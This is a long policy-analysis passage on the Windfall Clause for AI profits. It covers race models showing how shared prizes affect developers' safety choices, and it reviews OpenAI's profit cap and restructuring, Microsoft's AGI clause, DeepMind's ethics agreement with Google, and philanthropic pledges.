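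The firm has the most to gain from this fund. The projects would advertise the benefits of AI, and the firm's own experts could help run them. A company rich enough to owe a windfall would probably also have the best AI systems, so the pods would want to use them. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that the public might dislike seeing the money go back to the firm. They proposed that the firm could donate its services and deduct their value from what it owed, but only if a pod had asked for them.

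Valuing the services is difficult. If the firm spent $3 billion to provide computing that it would sell to customers for $10 billion, deducting the customer price would cancel $10 billion of debt for $3 billion. The firm might also have a seat on the body that approved the price. Deducting what the services cost the firm would be safer.

### Benefit without control

All three bodies would distribute money from AI but leave control of the technology with the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues say they sympathise with the objection that everyone should have a say over something so powerful, not just a share of the proceeds. They deliberately focus on who should benefit, because who should control AI is a more complex question that needs separate study. They rely on what they call a modest premise, that people should share the benefits of the technology widely. But they insist that decisions about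 spending the windfall should not remain in private hands.

This is a reasonable defence of the proposal's scope. A promise that costs little today is much easier to obtain than a transfer of power, and people can agree to share profits while disagreeing about who should run AI. Wide public control might also be slow or have its own dangers.

The reply is less convincing given the reasons for having a clause. One was that everyone exposed to the risks of AI deserves a share of its benefits, but a villager who receives $61 has some compensation for the risk and no say in how much risk the firm takes. Another was that concentrated wealth brings concentrated power, but in the $5 trillion example the firm would keep about 90% of its profit and all of its authority over the technology. It also seems inconsistent to demand a public voice in spending the other 10% while postponing the question of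 a public voice in the technology itself.

O'Keefe conceded to the Future of Life Institute that the project had no good solution to the problem of control, except perhaps to buy shares with the windfall or have firms pledge shares instead of cash. If the AI business were worth $50 trillion, buying a 10% stake would take about ten years of payments. The Oxford report recommends that any pledged shares be non-voting, to avoid legal complications over a change of control.

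The payments could weaken public support for regulating the firm that makes them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that citizens would have to weigh the benefits of regulating an AI monopoly against the loss of windfall income. A payment of $61 a year would hardly affect that choice, but people who received thousands of dollars might oppose rules that reduced the firm's profits.

A company can hand over control separately from income, as OpenAI has done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a special class of share that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The foundation could sell its entire 26% stake in the company without losing this control. A distributor could hold a similar share, but this would give the public little protection if the people who voted the share also ran the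 firm. Critics quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy complain that OpenAI's foundation and the company have essentially the same board, and contrast the foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, whose board is fully independent.

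## How a shared prize would change a race between developers

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to share money after a firm had won it, but the promise could also change how firms behave beforehand. A developer that gets everything if it wins and nothing if it loses has a reason to skip safety work that slows it down. Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, so it might make the race safer.

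### A toy case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms compete for a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. Both have pledged to donate half the prize to causes, and each firm values the donated money 60% as much as money it keeps. The winner keeps 50 and values the donation at 30, for a total of 80. The loser also values the donation at 30. The pledge therefore reduces the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 50.

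Now suppose each firm has an even chance of winning if both are careful. A firm that cuts corners raises its chance to 70% but creates a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Without the pledge, a careful firm expects 50 and a reckless one expects 56, so cutting corners is the better choice. With the pledge, a careful firm expects 55 and a reckless one expects 52.

The pledge works by giving each firm something to lose in a disaster even if its rival wins. The smaller gap alone would not be enough. If the firms placed no value on the causes, the winner would get 50 and the loser nothing, so the gap would again be 50. But a careful firm would expect 25 and a reckless one 28, so both would still cut corners.

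### The model

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Firms in the model compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly.

Each firm's capability, a number between 0 and some maximum, measures how fast it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. Each firm also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

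If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, the firm considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it considers the two equally bad.

Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can catch up by choosing safety s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning that way. Accepting defeat gives it (1 − e)s. The leader can afford to be careful only up to the point where the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

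s = Δ ÷ e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The clause adds two quantities. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how far the causes depart from a firm's own values. At 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 it considers the donation no better than a disaster. If there is no disaster, the payoffs become:

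Winner: 1 − τd

Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

Bova and colleagues show that the firms then behave as they would in a race with no clause but less enmity. The clause multiplies the original enmity by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd). In the toy case, τ is 0.5 and d is 0.4, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A firm leading by 0.25 would raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4.

The firms first decide whether to join, before anyone knows who is ahead. They then learn one another's capabilities and choose their safety levels. The firm with the highest score wins, and it pays the pledged share if no disaster follows.

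The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, an arrangement called an assurance contract. Without this condition, each firm might prefer to stay out while the others sign. If only one firm in the toy case signed, its rival would get 100 for winning and 30 for losing, compared with 80 and 30 if it signed too. Under the condition, a firm can't gain this advantage, because if it stays out, the clause binds no one. The Oxford proposal, by contrast, would bind each signatory whatever its rivals did.

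### When joining pays

The first finding is that firms are better off joining in a wide range of cases. The main example has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, they have nothing left to race for and the winner chooses full safety. Each firm then gets a certain payoff of 1 − d, where d is donation enmity, so both are better off joining if d is no higher than about 0.4.

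The firms gain even though they give away everything they could win. Without a clause or any risk of disaster, each would expect a payoff of 0.75. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the full pledge lowers this by 0.15, to 0.6, but without the pledge, the risk of disaster lowers it by 0.17, to 0.58.

The second finding is that firms join more readily when the competition is more dangerous. The table shows what Bova and colleagues' formulas give for their main example and three variations, again with the whole prize pledged.

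| Race | Risk of disaster without a clause | Lowest value of the causes at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 23% | 58% of the prize |
| Five firms instead of two | 45% | 33% of the prize |
| Maximum capability of 1, so the firms are closer together | 42% | 44% of the prize |
| Enmity of 1 instead of 0.5 | 42% | 29% of the prize |

With five firms, joining can benefit firms even if they value the causes less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign, because the negotiations might fail.

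Full safety in these cases requires a much larger pledge than the Oxford schedule's, which is about a tenth of the $5 trillion firm's profit. In the main example, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a 10% pledge would reduce the risk of disaster only from 22.9% to 21.6%, and a 50% pledge would reduce it to 14.8%. Either pledge would also leave the firms very slightly worse off than having no clause.

Bova and colleagues suggest that firms might accept even a full pledge because a windfall seems remote. A full pledge would be harder for a company's directors to defend than the Oxford schedule, since it would leave shareholders with none of the windfall.

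Firms must also care a lot about the causes. A company that answers to shareholders would find it hard to value a donated dollar at 58 cents, even allowing for the goodwill it would earn. People who fear that a disaster would kill everyone might easily value it that highly, because almost any use of the money would seem far better to them than a disaster. But they would probably think the same of a rival's victory, which would make the race fairly safe even without a clause. If enmity in the main example were 0.1, the risk without a clause would be only 5%, and firms would have to value the causes at 90% of the prize before a full pledge was worthwhile.

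### Whether the leader would want to leave

The third finding is that firms rarely want to withdraw from a clause after they learn one another's capabilities. Bova and colleagues studied a "late" clause, which firms negotiate when they already know who is ahead. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level and an expected payoff of 0.4 each. If donation enmity is 0.4, this leader does best under a clause that pledges 71% of the prize, just enough to make full safety its best choice. Its payoff rises to 0.71, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to 0.57. Bova and colleagues found that late clauses are often easier to agree on than early ones, and concluded that firms would have no incentive to abandon an early clause mid-race.

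This conclusion is too strong, as their own formulas show. A leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity would choose full safety without any clause, so the pledge only costs it money. Leads that large occur in 56% of races in the main example. If donation enmity is 0.4, a leader bound by a full pledge gets 0.6, so it would prefer no clause whenever it would expect more than 0.6 without one, which happens in 72% of races.

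Bova and colleagues compared early and late clauses by averaging the highest acceptable donation enmity over all races. The average includes leaders who are already fully safe, even though they would not benefit from any clause that costs them anything.

The finding holds up better in dangerous races. With five firms, the leader would want to leave in 44% of them, or 17% if each firm also considered a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A leader that wanted to leave would still have to escape a binding contract. If it succeeded, the damage to safety might be small, since it would have been fairly careful anyway, but the public would lose the money.

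The model makes several other assumptions that favour the clause. The race has one winner and one round, all firms value the causes equally and trust the winner to pay, and no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Bova and colleagues recommend further work on races with several winners and on clauses that firms can renegotiate.

### How much the prize matters

Sharing the prize can slow a race only if competition for the prize drives much of it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much it does, using a model of three competing developers. They race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

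Developers in this model move faster because they compete for a commercial prize and because each one bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. This share depends on which of the two causes is removed first, and it averages 65% over both orders. In a milder version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the corresponding figures are 69% and 44%.

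Gan, who calls the calibration illustrative, set the strength of the competition at the level that would make developers put half their computing power into research. The result is therefore a reason to think the prize matters if developers really race that fast, but it doesn't independently measure the prize's effect. A clause would also remove only part of the competition unless firms pledged the whole prize.

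Gan also found that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, which supports the condition that every competitor must join. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, so leading American companies can agree on a common text. But the accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and none of the six is Chinese.

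Researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain developers without a shared prize. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. If a catastrophe would hurt both competitors equally, whichever of them caused it, the harm counts the same whether a developer deploys first or waits. It therefore cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous danger does not deter deployment. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and using a windfall clause to give the loser a share of the prize.

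Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. In their model, a firm can pause because it knows its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. One difference is that their two firms adjust their speed continuously and can respond to each other, while Tan studies the timing of an irreversible deployment. If developers can see a rival slow down and respond in time, they may need a clause less.

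In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves, so their attitude to risk was not the only influence. These results fit the idea that fear of losing encourages people to cut corners, although a company's board might behave differently from participants in a simplified game.

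### When the chief executive directs the gifts

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that a clause could make a race worse if the winner's chief executive decided who received the money. Larks, a former equity analyst, had earlier questioned the clause's moral premise.

A chief executive who owns 10% of a company that wins a prize of 100 would control 10 without a clause. If the company had pledged half the prize and the executive directed the gifts, the executive would control 55, which is the donated 50 plus 10% of the remaining 50.

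Most people value control over charitable money less than money they can spend on themselves. But in this example, winning becomes more attractive if the executive values a dollar of charitable spending at more than 10 cents. Larks argued that many rich people have strong political interests, and that for them controlling a huge philanthropic fund would be roughly as good as personal wealth.

The executive's rivals would also have more to fear from losing, especially if they disagreed with the executive's politics. In the toy case, both firms valued the causes at 60%. Suppose instead that the winner valued its chosen causes at 90% and the loser valued them at 10%. The winner would get 95 and the loser 5, a gap of 90 instead of 50. Bova and colleagues recognised that donation enmity depends on how the money is allocated, but they use the same figure for the winner and the losers in their model.

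Larks added that executives who lose the race already have a small consolation, because their personal investments probably include shares in the winner. The clause would reduce that consolation by diverting part of the winner's profits. This point is weaker, since such holdings would usually be tiny compared with the prize.

One commenter asked whether board oversight would solve the problem. Larks thought it would help only a little. A board might stop an executive from buying yachts with the money, but it would probably let management choose between funding an opera house and a civil liberties group. Many technology companies also have weak boards, because their founders hold shares with extra votes or have filled the board with friends.

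Another commenter suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve the executive's incentives. But shareholders who already gave to charity could cut their other donations by the same amount, so the clause would change nothing for them.

The strongest reply is that in the Oxford sketches, the money would go to bodies the firm does not control. The table shows what each arrangement would mean for the executive who owns 10%.

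| Arrangement | Amount the executive controls after winning 100 |
|---|---|
| No clause | 10 |
| Half pledged, executive directs the gifts | 55 |
| Half pledged, shareholders direct the gifts in proportion to their holdings | 10 |
| Half pledged, independent distributor | 5 |

Larks answered that the essay was about how firms would implement a clause in practice. Larks knew of no firm that had made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust, and thought management would presumably have great influence over the design of one. The Oxford report is vulnerable to this reply because it leaves the choice of distributor open and would allow firms some influence over the spending.

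Larks proposed that firms should name the beneficiaries in advance, and thought the incentive to race would fall significantly if they all chose the same ones. The suggested beneficiaries included the United Nations, the American government, and everyone in the world through equal cash payments. Choosing the same beneficiaries would bring the clause closer to the model of Bova and colleagues, in which the causes are the same whichever firm wins. It would also require firms to settle who should receive the money, the hardest question about distribution, before signing.

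### Investors and firms that have not signed

Investors might prefer a company that has not promised to share its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern, because the clause could then help less public-spirited companies win the race.

At the rates in the sample schedule, the disadvantage would be limited. Even if investors valued a company solely for its chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the clause would make its shares worth about 10% less, and the company would have to sell about 11% more of them to raise the same amount. Pledging the entire windfall would do the most to make the race less intense, but it would also be the hardest pledge to finance because it would make those shares worthless.

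O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the distributor in shares instead of cash, and giving new investors preferred shares with a higher-priority claim on windfall profits. But priority matters most when there is too little money to pay everyone, and a company earning a windfall would have plenty. Investors would still object to any arrangement that reduced their part of the windfall.

The clause could exempt new shares completely, but the company could then dilute its pledge by issuing more. Suppose a company with 100 shares pledges half the windfall profit belonging to those shares. If it issues another 100 exempt shares, the pledge covers only a quarter of its total windfall. A young company that raised money many times and paid its staff in shares could reduce the pledge to almost nothing without breaking the contract.

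A clause that took effect only when every competitor had joined would prevent investors from moving their money to an existing rival. They could still back a company founded later, unless the clause lapsed when a serious competitor refused to join.

### Effects on innovation

Reducing the reward for success could also discourage useful research. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this effect to be small, because a windfall is so unlikely that it makes up very little of a firm's present value. They also noted that firms would keep at least half of each extra dollar under the proposed schedule.

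The first argument is doubtful for a company whose investors are betting on extraordinary success. Even an unlikely windfall can be the main reason people invest, since a 3% chance of one could account for nearly all of Anthropic's valuation. An endnote in the Oxford report cites evidence against the report's own claim from research on venture capital, where a few huge successes produce much of the return.

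O'Keefe and colleagues also argued that some loss of innovation might be acceptable. Developers do not bear all the harm their products may cause, so they may have too strong an incentive to advance quickly. The public has also paid for much of the basic research and education behind AI, and could reasonably expect a return even if that slowed innovation a little.

This defence is more consistent with the race argument than the claim that incentives would hardly change. The clause makes a race less intense by reducing the value of winning relative to losing, and it cannot do this to any great extent while leaving firms just as eager to win. Whether reduced eagerness is good or bad depends on how dangerous the race is.

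Taxes could make the effect on innovation much larger than intended. Larks noted that a firm could deduct only part of what it gave away, so it might owe both the tax and the clause payment on the same profit. If a government taxed profits at 60%, a firm in the clause's 50% bracket would owe more than a dollar on each extra dollar it earned. Larks suggested calculating the payment from profit after tax. In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed releasing firms from their obligations if the clause and taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit.

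## Profit caps and contract triggers that developers accepted before 2023

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to write any grounds for release into the contract before a firm signed it. AI developers had already made a few promises of their own about what would happen if they became extremely successful, and the best documented ended through renegotiation. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. Microsoft would also lose some of its rights under their contract once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to press reports, Google agreed that an ethics board would control any AGI that its subsidiary DeepMind created. Only OpenAI's profit cap set money aside for the public, while the agreements with Microsoft and Google were about who would control the technology.

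### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money and offer staff something like shares. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

OpenAI's first-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their investment. The company negotiated the limit separately with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

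TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $600 million, they would keep all of it. If it came to $5 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. The nonprofit's share of each extra dollar therefore jumps from zero to 100% at the cap, as in Bostrom's original windfall clause.

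O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent for their proposal, but the cap was much more demanding. It applied to an investor's total return over many years, while the Oxford schedule applies to one year's profit and takes nothing until that profit reaches 0.1% of gross world product. If all of OpenAI's investors and employees had reached their limits and the company then made a profit of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have been entitled to all of it, compared with $488 billion under the Oxford schedule in 2060.

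The nonprofit was well placed to enforce its claim to the money. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors.

However, three of the nonprofit's eight board members in March 2019 worked for the company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also warned from the start that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

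### How later investors' limits grew

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, after the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. In 2026, lawyers for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who was suing both companies, questioned Microsoft's chief executive in court about the return Microsoft had expected. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

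Microsoft's limit was about seven times its investment, so OpenAI did negotiate a lower multiple. But multiples are a poor guide to how much investors can take before the public gets any money. Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* summarises reports that the University of Michigan invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion. Microsoft's multiple was about a fourteenth of Michigan's, but its dollar limit was 46 times as high.

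The limits also grew. Under the memo's terms, Microsoft's target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. In 2023, The Information and The Economist had reported an annual rise of 20%. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected the public evidence, noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the increase.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion before everyone had received their targets. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, 100 times the value assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed. Beyond that, it would receive only what remained after the others had been paid in full.

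Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would reduce this remainder. If they applied to the whole $275 billion and OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, the total would reach $570 billion after four increases, $1.7 trillion after ten and $10.5 trillion after twenty, before inflation. The company's value would have to grow by more than 20% a year to bring the nonprofit closer to a payment.

There is a reasonable case for a rising limit. Investors who face a fixed limit do best by reaching it quickly, so they might press a developer to make money sooner than is safe. An annual increase compensates them for waiting, but 20% is generous, at twice the cost of capital that O'Keefe and colleagues assumed for a software firm. Musk recognised in his testimony that a cap can be too high to matter. When OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier statement that OpenAI would not breach its agreements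 as long as it capped investors' profits, Musk answered, according to Fortune (2026), "It depends on how high the cap is."

### The end of the cap

By 2025 some investors had made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. Investors in the two most recent rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. The Japanese investment company SoftBank could cut its promised investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

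In May 2025 Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did. This is a weak reason for removing a cap. If many developers share the market, none is likely to earn profits far above its investors' limits, so keeping the limits costs investors little unless they think extraordinary profits are still possible.

Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, had predicted that four companies would earn trillion-dollar profits from AI, and that he wanted SoftBank to be one of them. The commentary argued that early investors such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel would gain even more than SoftBank from lifting OpenAI's profit cap, because SoftBank had bought in at a high price and was unlikely to earn 100 times its money.

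Altman also called the structure "complex", which is a better argument. Each investor had negotiated its own limit, so two investors with equal stakes could have very different claims on the same profits. That would make it hard to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the caps were gone and that all shareholders now held ordinary equity. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received a stake of about 26% in the company.

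The nonprofit's claim was no longer remote by the time of the restructuring, when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, well above the $275 billion in the 2023 agreement. If a buyer had paid $500 billion for the whole company, those terms would have left up to $225 billion for the nonprofit. The true figure would have been lower, because later investors also had claims and the annual increases had begun. Investors would also have valued the company less if they had expected the caps to stay.

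The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent more than a year on the review and hired a financial adviser. Fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three main concerns, but the commitments she announced included no limit on investors' returns.

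Most of her conditions were about control. They confirm the nonprofit's power over the company's board, require the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and let a committee of the nonprofit halt the release of a model. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped the plan after the two attorneys general intervened. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also describes a restructuring in which the nonprofit keeps control.

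Musk challenged OpenAI's shift to a commercial business in court as a donor. His lawyer argued that his $38 million in early gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached by turning to profit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer replied that any such trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped giving, and that Musk had not proved an earlier violation. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and the restructuring stood.

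### Microsoft's rights after AGI

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the clause "weird" in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

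The term had the sensible purpose of letting a nonprofit decide what to do with AGI if it turned out to be enormously valuable or dangerous, without having already sold the rights to a large company. But the charter's definition is difficult to apply, because people can disagree about what counts as "most economically valuable work" and how reliably a machine must do it. OpenAI would also make the declaration that it had reached AGI, and it would gain from doing so.

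OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave investors. Under the contract, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

This definition tied the trigger to the profit cap. Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning Microsoft's full return. The definition protected Microsoft but had little to do with machine intelligence. A company could pass $100 billion by selling a limited but very popular product, and Alphabet earned more than that before tax in 2025 alone. A system that could do almost any job might still fail the test if competition kept its price low. If the investors' targets rose by 20%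 a year, the threshold presumably rose too.

The definition was also less precise than it looked, because the reported wording concerned what the company's systems were able to earn. Determining that requires a forecast, whereas an accountant can check past earnings.

Accounts of the 2023 agreement also differ. According to Luciano-Adams, Musk's lawyer said at the 2026 trial that the agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. This is hard to reconcile with a term that ended Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached, unless it ended only some of them.

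When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. The requirement resembles Bridge's suggestion that experts should settle disputes about a windfall. Microsoft's announcement did not name the experts, explain who would choose them or define what they should look for.

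The same agreement greatly reduced what depended on their verdict:

| Microsoft's right | What AGI would change under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Nothing, since the right ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive sale of access to its models for software developers | Would end |
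| Access to confidential research methods | Would end, or lapse in 2030 if that came first |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Would end |

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. Two months later they made a new agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total limit. Business Chief reported the limit as US$38bn in its headline. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

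OpenAI and Microsoft both gained from dropping the AGI clause. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Amazon was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, and Microsoft receives payments that a declaration of AGI cannot stop. If the clause also benefited the public, OpenAI's nonprofit was the only party to the talks with any duty to protect that benefit.

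### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Outsiders know about the safety terms of the sale only from the press, and the most important details come from a 2019 profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, a person familiar with the deal said that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the purchase. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

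On paper, DeepMind's agreement went further than either of OpenAI's promises, because it would have taken control of the technology away from DeepMind's owner. OpenAI's cap would only have redirected money, and its contract would have limited a partner's rights. But it is unclear who could have enforced DeepMind's agreement. The Verge noted in 2021 that the board's scope and membership had never been clear. DeepMind might have had a right to complain under the contract, but an owner can usually replace the directors of a subsidiary that wants to sue it.

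DeepMind's founders evidently wanted stronger protection. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded investor Reid Hoffman, whose foundation had backed OpenAI, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent. Their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind leave, according to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

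The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's talks with Alphabet had failed, in an account summarised by *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had suggested several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the negotiations in late April 2021. The ethics board that would review DeepMind's work was made up mostly of Google executives, making it very different from an independent board with control over AGI.

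DeepMind has since become more closely tied to its parent. Google merged it with its other main AI research group in April 2023 (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

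These events make it less likely that anyone inside DeepMind could enforce the original agreement if Google objected, but they do not prove that Google broke or cancelled it. Google also had little financial reason to give up control, since it had paid for the research and DeepMind depended on Google's money and computers. Hoffman's $1 billion would not have replaced that support for long.

### Promises to give money away

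Promises by donors are a useful comparison because some are legally binding and others are not. O’Keefe and colleagues discuss three of them.

Founders Pledge asks technology entrepreneurs to make a binding promise to give charity a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. A founder who pledges 5% and sells shares for $100 million owes charity $5 million. This is the closest existing parallel to the Windfall Clause, because founders make the promise while their shares may still turn out to be worthless. The pledge is easier to apply than the clause, since the trigger is a sale at a known price and the founder has the cash to pay.

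Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, launched by Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett, promise to give away more than half their wealth. The pledge is not legally binding, so a signatory who gives nothing risks only criticism. Signatories are already rich when they sign, so they know roughly what the pledge will cost them.

Before its 2004 stock market listing, Google announced that it intended to contribute about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form", along with employees' time. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. The wording left Google free to decide how to pay and how to value what it gave. One percent of Alphabet's 2025 pre-tax profit would be about $1.6 billion, nearly four times the $407 million that the Oxford schedule would have required for that year. A flat 1% of profit would also raise more than the clause from any company below the windfall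 threshold.

A promise may influence the person who makes it even if no court would enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people gave more when they had committed beforehand, partly because giving up money they do not yet have feels less like a loss. They caution that the studies may not apply to firms, although they could apply to firms' leaders. Those leaders may leave before the money arrives.

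A voluntary offer to share profits can be weak when a company makes it after the profits have come. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made a fortune by selling uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. The people of the colony, who were supposed to benefit, had no part in the decision.

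### Who wanted the terms kept

The table compares the main promises. The details of DeepMind's agreement and of the AGI clause before 2025 come from press reports.

| Promise | Trigger | Obligation | Who could insist on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | An investor reaches an agreed return | The excess goes to the nonprofit | The nonprofit, or an attorney general on the public's behalf | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
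| Microsoft's AGI clause | OpenAI reaches AGI | Microsoft loses rights | OpenAI | The companies weakened it in 2025 and dropped it in 2026 |
| DeepMind's agreement | DeepMind creates AGI | An ethics board takes control | Unclear | Current status unknown |
| Founders Pledge | A founder sells shares | The founder gives a set percentage to charity | The charity that holds the pledge | Still a binding promise when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote |
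| Giving Pledge | None beyond great wealth | The signatory gives away over half | Nobody | Depends on each signatory |
| Google's 1% | The stock market listing | Google gives about 1% of equity and profits | Nobody | Google began giving in 2005 |

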